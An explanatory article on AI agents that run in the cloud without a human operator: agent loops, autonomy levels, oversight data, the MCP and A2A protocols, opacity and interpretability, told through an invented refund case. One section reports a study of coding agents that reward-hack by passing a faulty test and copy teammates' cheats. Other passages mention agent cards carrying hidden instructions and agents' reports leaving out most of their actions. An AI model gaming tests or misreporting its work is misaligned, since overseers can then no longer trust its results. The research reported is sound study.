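# AI Services That Run in the Cloud Without a Human Operator, and Why Users Cannot See How They Decide

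## What does an AI service do when it runs in the cloud without a human operator?

An AI service is software that runs an AI model for people or other programs over a network. It receives a request and returns an answer or carries out a task. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. It learns to do this from very large collections of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training rather than written by hand. "In the cloud" means that the model and the software around it run in a data centre, while the user's phone or laptop only sends the request and displays the result.

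Most people know AI services as chatbots, where a person reads each answer before anything is done with it. Many newer services start automatically when an event occurs, look up information, use other companies' services and then act, with no person taking part in the individual case. Software that acts on a user's behalf is spreading fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating computer work, more than quintupled between January and June 2026. The people who receive the results of such work, or are the subject of them, usually see only the result. This is called opacity, which means that a particular person cannot find out how a system reached its result.

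Such a service involves four parties. The provider builds or hosts the model or the service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the service on its own customers, staff or applicants. The user gives the service a task or receives its output. The affected person is whoever a decision is about. A bank customer who asks a loan service for credit is both a user and an affected person, whereas a job applicant whose CV a recruiter feeds into a screening service is affected without dealing with the service at all. There is often more than one provider, because companies commonly build the services they sell on another company's model.

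### The agent loop

An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it stops. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and calls the software that runs the cycle and carries out the actions the "harness". The harness is necessary because a language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a database or make a payment on its own. Instead, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. The harness then runs that software and returns the result to the model as text.

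In outline the loop looks like this:

```
when a trigger fires:
    context = instructions + triggering event + records + memory
    repeat:
        output = model(context)       # reasoning text, then a tool call or a closing message
        if output has no tool call:
            stop                      # the task is finished
        if the rules require approval for this call:
            wait for a person
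        result = harness runs the tool call
        context = context + output + result
        if steps, time or money run out:
            stop and report an error
```

An AI service can start running when a person types a request, an email arrives, a scheduled time comes or another program raises an alarm. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' sessions in the cloud of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, records what started almost every session. People started most of them, by mentioning the agent in a comment on a proposed change (29.5%), assigning it an issue (18.0%) or typing a prompt into the website (15.9%), among other ways. A failed automatic job started 1.9% of sessions, and a security, quality or coverage alert started 0.3%. Another 10.8% came through programming interfaces, chat and outside tools, where a person may or may not have been behind the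 request. So, at least on GitHub, it is still unusual for a coding session to start clearly without a person. In customer service, by contrast, a customer who only meant to write to the shop can start a run.

The context is all the text the model has to work from in that run. It contains the deployer's instructions (which the user ordinarily never sees), the triggering event, any records the harness has fetched, and memory, meaning notes the harness saved from earlier runs. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole context each time, a little longer than before.

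The model produces its output from its input text. Many current models first write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, to work through the task, and then write a tool call. The harness runs the call and appends the result, and the model starts again from the longer text. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that a user request led on average to about 8 steps and 11 tool calls, and that tool results, rather than new user messages, triggered most of the steps. So much of the new text that steers an agent after the opening request comes from other software.

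The run ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A run is unattended when no person is waiting at the outline's approval line, or when the rules never send a call there.

### An invented example: the coat

In a made-up example, a customer emails an online shop to ask for a refund on a 120-euro coat. The email is the trigger. The harness puts together the context: the email, a short summary of the customer's earlier messages, and the shop's instructions, which include a rule to refuse any refund if the customer's fraud score is above 0.75.

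The model's first tool call looks up the order, and the record comes back: one coat, 120 euros, delivered twelve days ago. A search of the returns policy comes next, and the policy allows refunds within thirty days. The model then writes a call to a service that belongs to another company, which sells fraud scores between 0 and 1. This is a handoff, the passing of a task or data from one AI service to another, and it goes through whatever communication protocol the two companies share. The harness sends the customer's details and order history, and a single number comes back, 0.81. The model writes a few lines of reasoning text, to the effect that the order is within the period but the score is over the limit. Its fourth tool call sends the customer an email of two lines:

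> Thank you for contacting us about your order.
> Unfortunately we are unable to offer a refund in this case.

On the fifth pass the output contains no tool call, so the run ends. The whole run might take less than a minute.

| What the system processed | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| The customer's email | The same email, in the sent folder |
| A summary of the customer's earlier messages | Nothing |
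| The shop's instructions, with the limit of 0.75 | Nothing |
| The order record | The order confirmation |
| The returns policy, which allows thirty days | The same policy, on the shop's website |
| The details that went to the fraud-scoring company | Nothing |
| The fraud score of 0.81 | Nothing |
| The model's reasoning text | Nothing |
| The reply | Two lines |

The customer can see all the evidence for the refund but none of what counted against it. A customer who checks the policy will find that the coat qualifies and conclude that the shop has made a mistake or is breaking its own rules. The shop's staff can see more if the shop keeps a trace, a time-ordered record of the model calls, tool calls and results. They can then read everything in the left-hand column, but they still can't tell where the 0.81 came from.

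Agents' reports on their own work leave out a great deal, even when the reader is the person who set the task. Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions of programmers working with coding agents, containing 355,942 tool calls. According to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, the agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone who had only the report could recover about a fifth of the action log. The reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned it. One of the study's validation checks failed, so the researchers call the reports thin but do not call them false. A programmer who distrusts such a report may at least be able to open the log, but the shop's customer has no log to check.

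### Five levels of autonomy

"Without an operator" means only that no clerk at the shop looked at the refund request. People still wrote the instructions, set the limit at 0.75 when it could have been 0.85, and signed the contract with the fraud-scoring company. A manager may read through last week's refusals on Monday. None of these people had heard of this coat, but they can answer for the choices they made.

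A common definition of autonomy in robotics is the ability to work "without a human operator for a protracted period of time", and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from that definition. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about military systems, instead describes systems that carry out critical tasks "without contemporaneous human input or oversight". The word "contemporaneous" is useful because the shop's system does have human input, but that input came months earlier and applied to every refund at once.

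Control comes in degrees. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later case. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, and who name each level after the user's remaining role. The last column below applies the levels to the coat, with a shop clerk in the user's place.

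| Level | The user's role | What the user does | The refund at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk handles the case and has the agent summarise the policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk checks the order while the agent searches the policy |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent handles the case and asks the clerk what to make of a score of 0.81 |
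| 4 | Approver | Signs off on certain actions and clears obstacles | The agent does everything, and the clerk confirms before the email goes out |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch the log and switch the agent off | The email goes out, and the clerk may read the log later |

The names on Feng and colleagues' scale are easy to misread because they describe the person's role, while other scales name the machine's. On their scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent does the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, also reproduces the levels of Morris and colleagues, where level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and the AI advises the person.

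Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A developer can instruct even a very capable agent to ask before each step. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. The refund agent is similar, since it has only four tools and runs without a human operator.

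Level 4 may provide less human oversight than it appears to. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who click "yes" without reading, and about how an agent can identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The coat example shows another problem. A shop that wants a human to check refunds will probably require approval for payments, such as those above 200 euros. Refusing a refund involves no payment, so the agent could do it without approval. An agent that the shop classifies as level 4 would then run at level 5 when it refuses refunds, which are the cases customers complain about.

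Feng and colleagues define the user as whatever entity, human or AI, issues the first request. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes leaving a set of coding agents to build features for a phone app overnight. One AI session acted as manager. It started a new agent for each feature, approved the agent's plan, had two other AI systems review the code, and merged the result. Eleven features were ready after 14.6 hours. Every plan in that night's records has an approval, but none came from a person. An "approved" entry in a trace is therefore weak evidence that a person reviewed the work.

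How common level 5 agents are depends on how strictly one reads the definition. *Defining AI Agents* repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products as of the end of 2025, places agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. It places business agents at levels 1 to 2 while staff are designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are deployed. The disagreement is probably mostly about wording. Read strictly, level 5 means that humans have no way to intervene, and few products fit that description. A looser reading, in which nobody does intervene once a run has begun, is much easier to meet.

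*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, notes that people who hand over long tasks often face a crude choice between approving every step and letting the agent run to the end, then reading its report. It also finds that the same capability can expose users to different failures, depending on how much work the agent does between the points where a person is involved. One can try to measure this amount of work.

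### How long agents work alone, and how often people step in

The fullest public measurement is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which provides the Claude models. Anthropic studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through its public interface.

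In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working on its own until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shrank somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the whole explanation and that existing models could handle more independence than users gave them.

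People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Newer users approved all the agent's actions in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems right for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but it is less clear that it would hold for a shop manager overseeing a thousand refund emails. A later Anthropic study found a similar pattern in delegation, with Claude doing more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject of the session.

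The sample from the public interface comes closer to services like the refund agent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Claude did the classifying, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls. Tasks that scored high for autonomy included checking the health of computer systems, sending meeting reminders and triaging customer-service requests. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

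Later figures come mostly from OpenAI and describe its own staff. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, because the total adds together the hours of agents running at the same time. Totals were much lower outside the company, where about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week the researchers examined. According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August.

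The September report also found that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported on a November follow-up, which found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These hours are the time a person would need and don't directly measure how long the agent ran. OpenAI's estimates of success also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures come from a company whose staff know these tools unusually well.

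These findings may not apply to the refund desk, because the best data on how long agents work alone exclude many of the runs that nobody was watching to begin with. Anthropic's turn lengths come from interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues left out turns that ran as part of a batch script.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary businesses, drawing on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems that were in use or in pilot between April and November 2025. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Most served a company's own employees (52%) or its outside customers (40%). The teams often kept a human expert as the last check on what the agent produced, and preferred simple designs because they could control them. But 15 of the 20 systems in the interviews could work without anyone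 waiting for an answer, and some processed requests in batches every hour or overnight. The survey's respondents came largely through the researchers' own professional networks. The survey is also a year old, and OpenAI's figures doubled in seven months, so the 68% may well be out of date.

The length of a run is a poor guide to what is at stake. Blahunka's agents worked through a whole night, but the model was active for only 26% of that time, the rest was spent waiting, and the developer could inspect the resulting features in the morning. The refund agent completes a decision about a person and sends it in five passes through the loop, well within the ten steps that Pan and colleagues took as a mark of caution.

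### Kinds of opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person cannot access, or cannot survey, the steps that would justify its result. Whether the refund agent is opaque therefore depends on the person. It is opaque to the customer in nearly every respect. To a shop employee who has the trace, only the fraud score is opaque. An engineer at the fraud-scoring company may know which records the score drew on, but does not know that a shop used it to refuse a refund.

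Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, sorted the causes of opacity into three kinds, and most later writing builds on that division. One cause is deliberate secrecy. The shop could have written "your fraud score was too high" but did not, perhaps to avoid helping fraudsters or to avoid an argument. Müller calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", even though the bank could find out the reasons. This kind of secrecy is not specific to AI, and whoever keeps the secret can end it.

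Another cause is a lack of technical knowledge. Most customers would not know what to do with the complete trace if the shop sent it to them. Wood and Rebera think Burrell's word for this, "illiteracy", is too narrow. A person may be competent to understand a system in principle and still fail in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to go through, or because the developers retrain and replace it every few weeks, before a review is complete.

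Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. The refund agent's weights turn its context into a refusal, but even an expert with full access and plenty of time may be unable to translate them into a list of reasons. Müller uses "standard opacity" for cases in which the experts do not know what the system does, and "deep opacity" for cases in which they could not possibly know. How much of present-day AI is deeply opaque is disputed and partly an empirical question.

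A fourth cause is that services call other services, which scatters the knowledge across companies. The fraud-scoring company holds whatever produced the score of 0.81. The shop holds the limit of 0.75 and the trace. The provider of the language model has handled each request to the model, perhaps without being able to tell that the five belong together. Anthropic writes that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, and that it knows little about the systems its customers build. The AI Agent Index calls this condition "accountability fragmentation". Most of the 30 products it covers are built on a model from one of a few companies, with further layers from other companies on top, and no single company is clearly responsible for the whole.

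Scattered knowledge can look like secrecy to the customer, since in both cases somebody has information that the customer does not. But when knowledge is scattered, one company's openness is not enough to fix the problem. A shop that decided to be completely open could tell the customer about the score and the limit, but it could not explain the score because it does not know how the score was produced. A full account would require the cooperation of at least two companies, one of which has no dealings with the customer.

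All of this is more serious when no human is operating the service. Wood and Rebera describe security staff whose object-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If a human decides what happens next, they can check the video and see that there is no weapon. If the same system is part of a weapon that engages targets by itself, there may be no way to stop the mistake. A refused refund is less serious, but a clerk who saw 0.81 next to an ordinary order might have phoned the customer before refusing. The customer could also have asked the clerk about the decision afterwards, although clerks do not always give a true account of why they did something.

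All four causes concern how a decision was made, and a person who wonders about that already knows that a system was involved. The customer with the coat may not know this, because they cannot tell from the two lines whether a clerk or a program wrote them. People may not know that an AI made a decision, or may not know how it did so, and either can occur without the other. A shop could add "this reply is automated" to its email and explain nothing. It could also explain the score and the limit in full but sign the email as the customer-service team, leaving the customer to assume that a member of staff had considered them. Someone who believes that a clerk refused the refund will probably ask for the manager and has no reason to ask about a score.

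## How do AI services pass data and tasks to one another?

One company sent another the fraud score used to decide the coat refund as a short piece of text. Companies' software has exchanged such messages for decades, usually through a connection that programmers built for that one purpose. AI services increasingly rely instead on shared protocols, which are published rules for what the messages contain. A shared protocol lets a model use a service that the model's developers have never seen.

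AI services pass data and tasks to one another mostly through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the two as complementary, because an agent that receives a task over A2A may then use MCP to call the tools it needs.

### From a model to a tool

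MCP has a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that contains the model, such as the shop's refund agent. The server is the software that offers tools, and it may belong to another company. The host runs a separate client for each server to carry messages between them. When the current version came out in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

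Suppose the fraud-scoring company offers its score through an MCP server. First the client sends a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description in plain language and a list of the inputs it needs. The model reads the description to work out what the tool is for, and writes a call. Simplified, and with invented content, the call looks like this:

```json
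{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "fraud_score",
              "arguments": { "email": "customer@example.com",
                             "delivery_address": "12 Example Street",
                             "orders_last_year": 9,
                             "refunds_last_year": 3 } } }
```

The server runs its own model or database query and sends back the result:

```json
{ "result": { "structuredContent": { "score": 0.81 },
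              "isError": false } }
```

The harness adds the 0.81 to the refund agent's context, and the run continues.

The scoring company learns the four facts in the call and which software sent it. It does not learn what the customer wrote, that the shop refuses refunds above 0.75, or that this customer got no money back. This limit follows a design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), which says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. Most customers would probably want this, since otherwise every company that supplied a tool could read their emails. But it also means the scoring company gets no chance to notice when one of its scores leads to an odd result.

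The July version also removed sessions, so each request is now independent. To link two calls, the server must issue an identifier that the model must include in the next call.

The shop learns the tool's description and its result. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result can be anything from a long record to a single number, and a server may publish a schema, a formal description of the fields it will return. The scoring company could include a margin of error and a list of reasons in its schema, but the protocol does not require either. Under the protocol, an error report should give the model enough detail to correct its request and try again, but a successful call needs no such explanation, even if the answer is wrong.

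The same page recommends a "human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and it advises applications to show people the inputs before sending them. It uses "should" for both, which in technical standards means a recommendation rather than a requirement. The page also doesn't require any particular form of user interaction. A service that runs all night with nobody watching can still use the protocol, although it doesn't follow the advice.

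### From one agent to another

Google published the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the final text of version 1.0 to March 2026. Since August, A2A has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

An A2A exchange begins with an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The company that runs the agent writes the card. The requesting agent's model may read it, which creates a security problem. Ghumare cites work by Palo Alto Networks on cards that imitate a trusted agent but change the address, and cards with instructions hidden in their descriptions.

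If the fraud-scoring company ran an agent instead of a simple tool, the shop's agent would read the card and send a message such as "Assess the fraud risk of this order", with the order details attached. The reply would contain a task with an identifier and a state, for instance "working". The scoring agent might need to know whether the billing and delivery addresses match. It would then set the state to "input required" and attach the question, and the shop's agent would answer in a second message with the same task identifier. No person needs to be present for any of this. When the work is done, the output comes back as an artifact, the protocol's word for whatever a task produces:

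```json
{ "task": { "id": "task-417",
            "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
            "artifacts": [ { "artifactId": "a-1",
                             "name": "Fraud assessment",
                             "parts": [ { "data": { "score": 0.81 } } ] } ] } }
```

Before returning a result, the scoring agent might have called three other companies, found that two disagreed, and picked one answer. The shop would see only that the state had changed from "working" to "completed".

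The specification is designed to let agents keep their internal workings private. One goal is for agents to exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". Its guiding principles include "Opaque Execution", under which agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This privacy is useful because two companies can cooperate without revealing how their products work, and either can replace its model without breaking the other's software. The wording still permits disclosure, because "without needing to" does not forbid it.

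| | What the requesting side learns | What the answering side learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool call | The tool's description, and its result or error | The inputs, and which software sent them | The server's workings from the host, and the rest of the conversation from the server |
| A2A task | The agent card, the task's states, any questions, and the artifact | The messages and files it receives, and the client's credentials | Each agent's reasoning, memory and tools from the other |

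A2A also lets agents pass on requests for permission. An agent that needs a password or a person's approval can set its task to "authorisation required". The client may then ask a human, another agent or a service, or pass the request further up the chain if it is working for someone else. The agent that made the request may have no way of knowing whether a person ever saw it.

### What a handoff loses

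Suppose the scoring company's records contained more than its answer. The score of 0.81 was the middle of a range from 0.58 to 0.93, which was wide because the company had little data on this customer. The main reason for the score was a disputed card payment at the same address. The record of that payment came from a data broker and was three years old, and it was a previous tenant who had disputed the payment.

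The shop's agent receives only the score, 0.81. It does not receive the range, which extends well below the shop's limit, so it treats an uncertain score like a reliable one. It also cannot trace the claim back to the broker, where somebody might have corrected it. Without the reason for the score, it cannot compare the date of the disputed payment with the date the customer moved in, which the shop may well have on file. The score itself is also ambiguous, since 0.81 might mean that 81% of such customers turn out to be fraudulent, or only that this customer ranks above 81% of the others.

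Information also gets lost in the other direction. The shop reported three refunds in the past year but left out that two were for parcels it had sent to the wrong address.

An A2A artifact must have an identifier and some content. It may also have a name, a description and free-form extra data, but it has no set field for a source, a degree of confidence or a reason. Agents could add one through an optional extension. In the specification's climate research example, a citation extension attaches a source's title, web address and supporting sentence to a claim. But if a client asks for an extension that the other agent does not support, the agent should normally carry on without it. A shop that wanted sources would have to check whether a score came with any, and decide what to do if it did not.

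A warning can also get lost when an agent sends it in a message instead of in the artifact with the result. The scoring agent might send a status message during the task saying that it had found little data. The specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some, and the agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. The client would still receive the score in the artifact, even if it missed the warning.

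Small losses add up along a chain. If each handoff keeps a relevant fact with probability 0.95, and the handoffs are independent, the probability that the fact survives five of them is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

So the last service lacks the fact in almost one case in four, even though each handoff looks reliable. For the whole chain to keep the fact with a probability of 0.95, each handoff would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.99.

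It is reasonable to assume that each handoff loses information independently when each agent writes a new summary for the next, because each summary can leave something else out. This assumption fits less well when every service uses the same fixed format. If the format has no field for 5% of the relevant facts, those facts are lost at the first handoff, while the other 95% can pass through any number of handoffs intact. A shared format with fields for sources and uncertainty would therefore help most in long chains, if the services filled them in.

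### Finding the agent that made the mistake

When a chain of agents produces a wrong result, somebody has to work out where the error occurred. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this from the logs. They collected failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm had assembled 126 of them, and developers had designed the other, a team of five agents called Magentic-One, by hand. The tasks were practical questions that required, for example, browsing the web or reading files.

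The researchers defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In their notation, $Z(\tau)=1$ means that the run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ put right. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0,$$

and where several mistakes qualify, the first one counts. Three experts labelled 184 failures in this way, which took them about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them, so even the answer key depends partly on judgment.

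Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tried three methods. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly better than random guessing, which would have averaged about 11.6% across the two kinds of system.

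Half of the tests gave the model the correct answer to the original question, which a person investigating a real failure may not have. Without that answer, the step-by-step method found the decisive step in 15.3% of failures in the algorithm-built systems, below the 19.1% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

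The methods did better on the whole collection than on single cases. For Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This would help a company decide which part of its system to repair, but would be much less useful to a customer who wants to know what happened in one case.

Combining two of the methods helped a little. When the model first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps, it found the decisive step in 12.3% of Magentic-One's failures, up from 7.9%, but it had to process far more text. Two models built to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently beat GPT-4o. These models are all old now, and current ones probably do better.

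However, better models would not solve the more basic problem that records may be split across services. In these experiments, one log contained everything the agents wrote. A real request can cross an A2A connection to an agent that calls several MCP servers, and Ghumare reports complaints from developers that each layer keeps separate records. If the shop holds one part of the log and the scoring company holds another, neither can run the test that Zhang and colleagues ran.

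### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents that share a workspace can also pick up habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The instructions forbade agents from writing code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

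The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. About these agents, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

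The file might have shown the agents how to cheat, or it might have suggested that cheating was allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the label. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, single agents had no cheat to copy. Of the 68 that read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that saw an empty file. Apparent permission therefore has a large effect of its own. But the example matters too, because many agents copied cheats that they could see had been rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

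Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. A warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating considerably. The warning was much less effective when the cheat was labelled as accepted by the system; 82% of agents then cheated despite it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

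The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so models from the same company are not all reliably immune.

The way agents passed on their work also affected how often they cheated. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file. Passing on only notes removed most of the increase in cheating, but it would also drop a useful warning.

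These experiments cover only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown that refund agents copy each other's shortcuts in this way. But the results do reveal a problem for anyone investigating a single decision. An inspector who tested one of these agents alone would see it cheat 7% of the time and might conclude that it was fairly trustworthy, without seeing the file from other agents that caused its behaviour in the team.

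### Messages without words

Anyone with access to the messages in these exchanges could read them, including the 0.81, the question about the addresses and the copied code. But some researchers want agents to stop communicating in words, because words are slow and lose information.

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all its computation on those. To send a message as text, it converts the result back into words, one piece at a time, and the receiving model converts the words into vectors again. Each piece of text records only the option chosen, not the alternatives that the model had also given some weight. Sending the vectors directly avoids both conversions and keeps more of what the first model computed.

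Agents built on the same model can in principle use each other's vectors directly. Agents built on different models would need a translator, because each model has learned its own way of representing things as numbers.

A log of such an exchange would contain thousands of numbers instead of sentences. The numbers have no standard meaning, because a vector means something only in relation to the weights of the model that produced or receives it. An investigator could store the whole message and still not know whether it contained a fraud score, a doubt about the score or an instruction to ignore the doubt.

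For now the method needs access to the internals of both models, so it suits a single company running all the agents better than two separate companies. The protocols would allow it, however. A2A messages can already consist of raw bytes, and A2A does not require them to be readable by people.

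## Why can't a decision be read from inside the model?

Some automated decisions are easy to read. Take an invented credit score with three factors. Every applicant starts with 600 points, loses 40 for each missed payment and 1 for each percent of their credit limit in use, and gains 5 for each year with the bank:

$$\text{score} = 600 - 40m - u + 5y.$$

An applicant with two missed payments, 30% of the limit in use and six years with the bank scores 600 − 80 − 30 + 30 = 520. If the bank lends only to people with at least 550 points, anyone who has the formula can see why it refused the loan. The two missed payments took off 80 points. With only one, the applicant would have scored 560 and got the loan. The formula does not show why a missed payment takes off 40 points and not 20, but an applicant who thinks 40 is too harsh knows which number to object to.

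This works because each factor adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the other factors are. In a neural network, the kind of program behind language models and many systems that score people, the amount a factor adds or subtracts can depend on the other factors.

### Many numbers acting together

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a new number, its activation, to the next layer. A very simple neuron with two inputs might compute

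$$h = \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

A neuron with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, might output 0 if only one of them is 1, and 1 if both are. The input $a$ doesn't add a fixed amount to the result, because its effect depends on $b$. One neuron like this is easy to understand. But in a language model with billions of weights, each layer works on the output of the layer before, so the effect of any one weight depends on much of the rest of the calculation.

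A model is harder to read because most of its neurons do not stand for just one thing, such as "late payment". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of Anthropic's models, that a single neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers think part of the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

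A simplified example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this is possible. Training could give each concept its own combination of the two activations:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Many refunds | 1 | 0 |
| New address | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Foreign card | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a new address or a foreign card, and only the second neuron distinguishes them. If the customer has both, the activations add up to −1 and 0. The first neuron then has the opposite of its value for "many refunds", and the second has the same value as if neither concept were present. The arrangement works well enough when few of the concepts are present at once. But someone who inspects the neurons one by one will not find the three concepts, even though the neurons together encode all of them.

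Seeing all of a model's numbers therefore does not explain its decision. Suppose the company that scored the coat customer at 0.81 used a neural network. Its engineers could print every weight and activation behind that score, giving them a complete and correct record of the calculation, and still be unable to tell the customer why the score was high.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

One way around this is to ignore the inside of the network and observe how the output changes with the input. Feature attribution methods divide credit for an output among the inputs. A widely used one relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint project among its participants.

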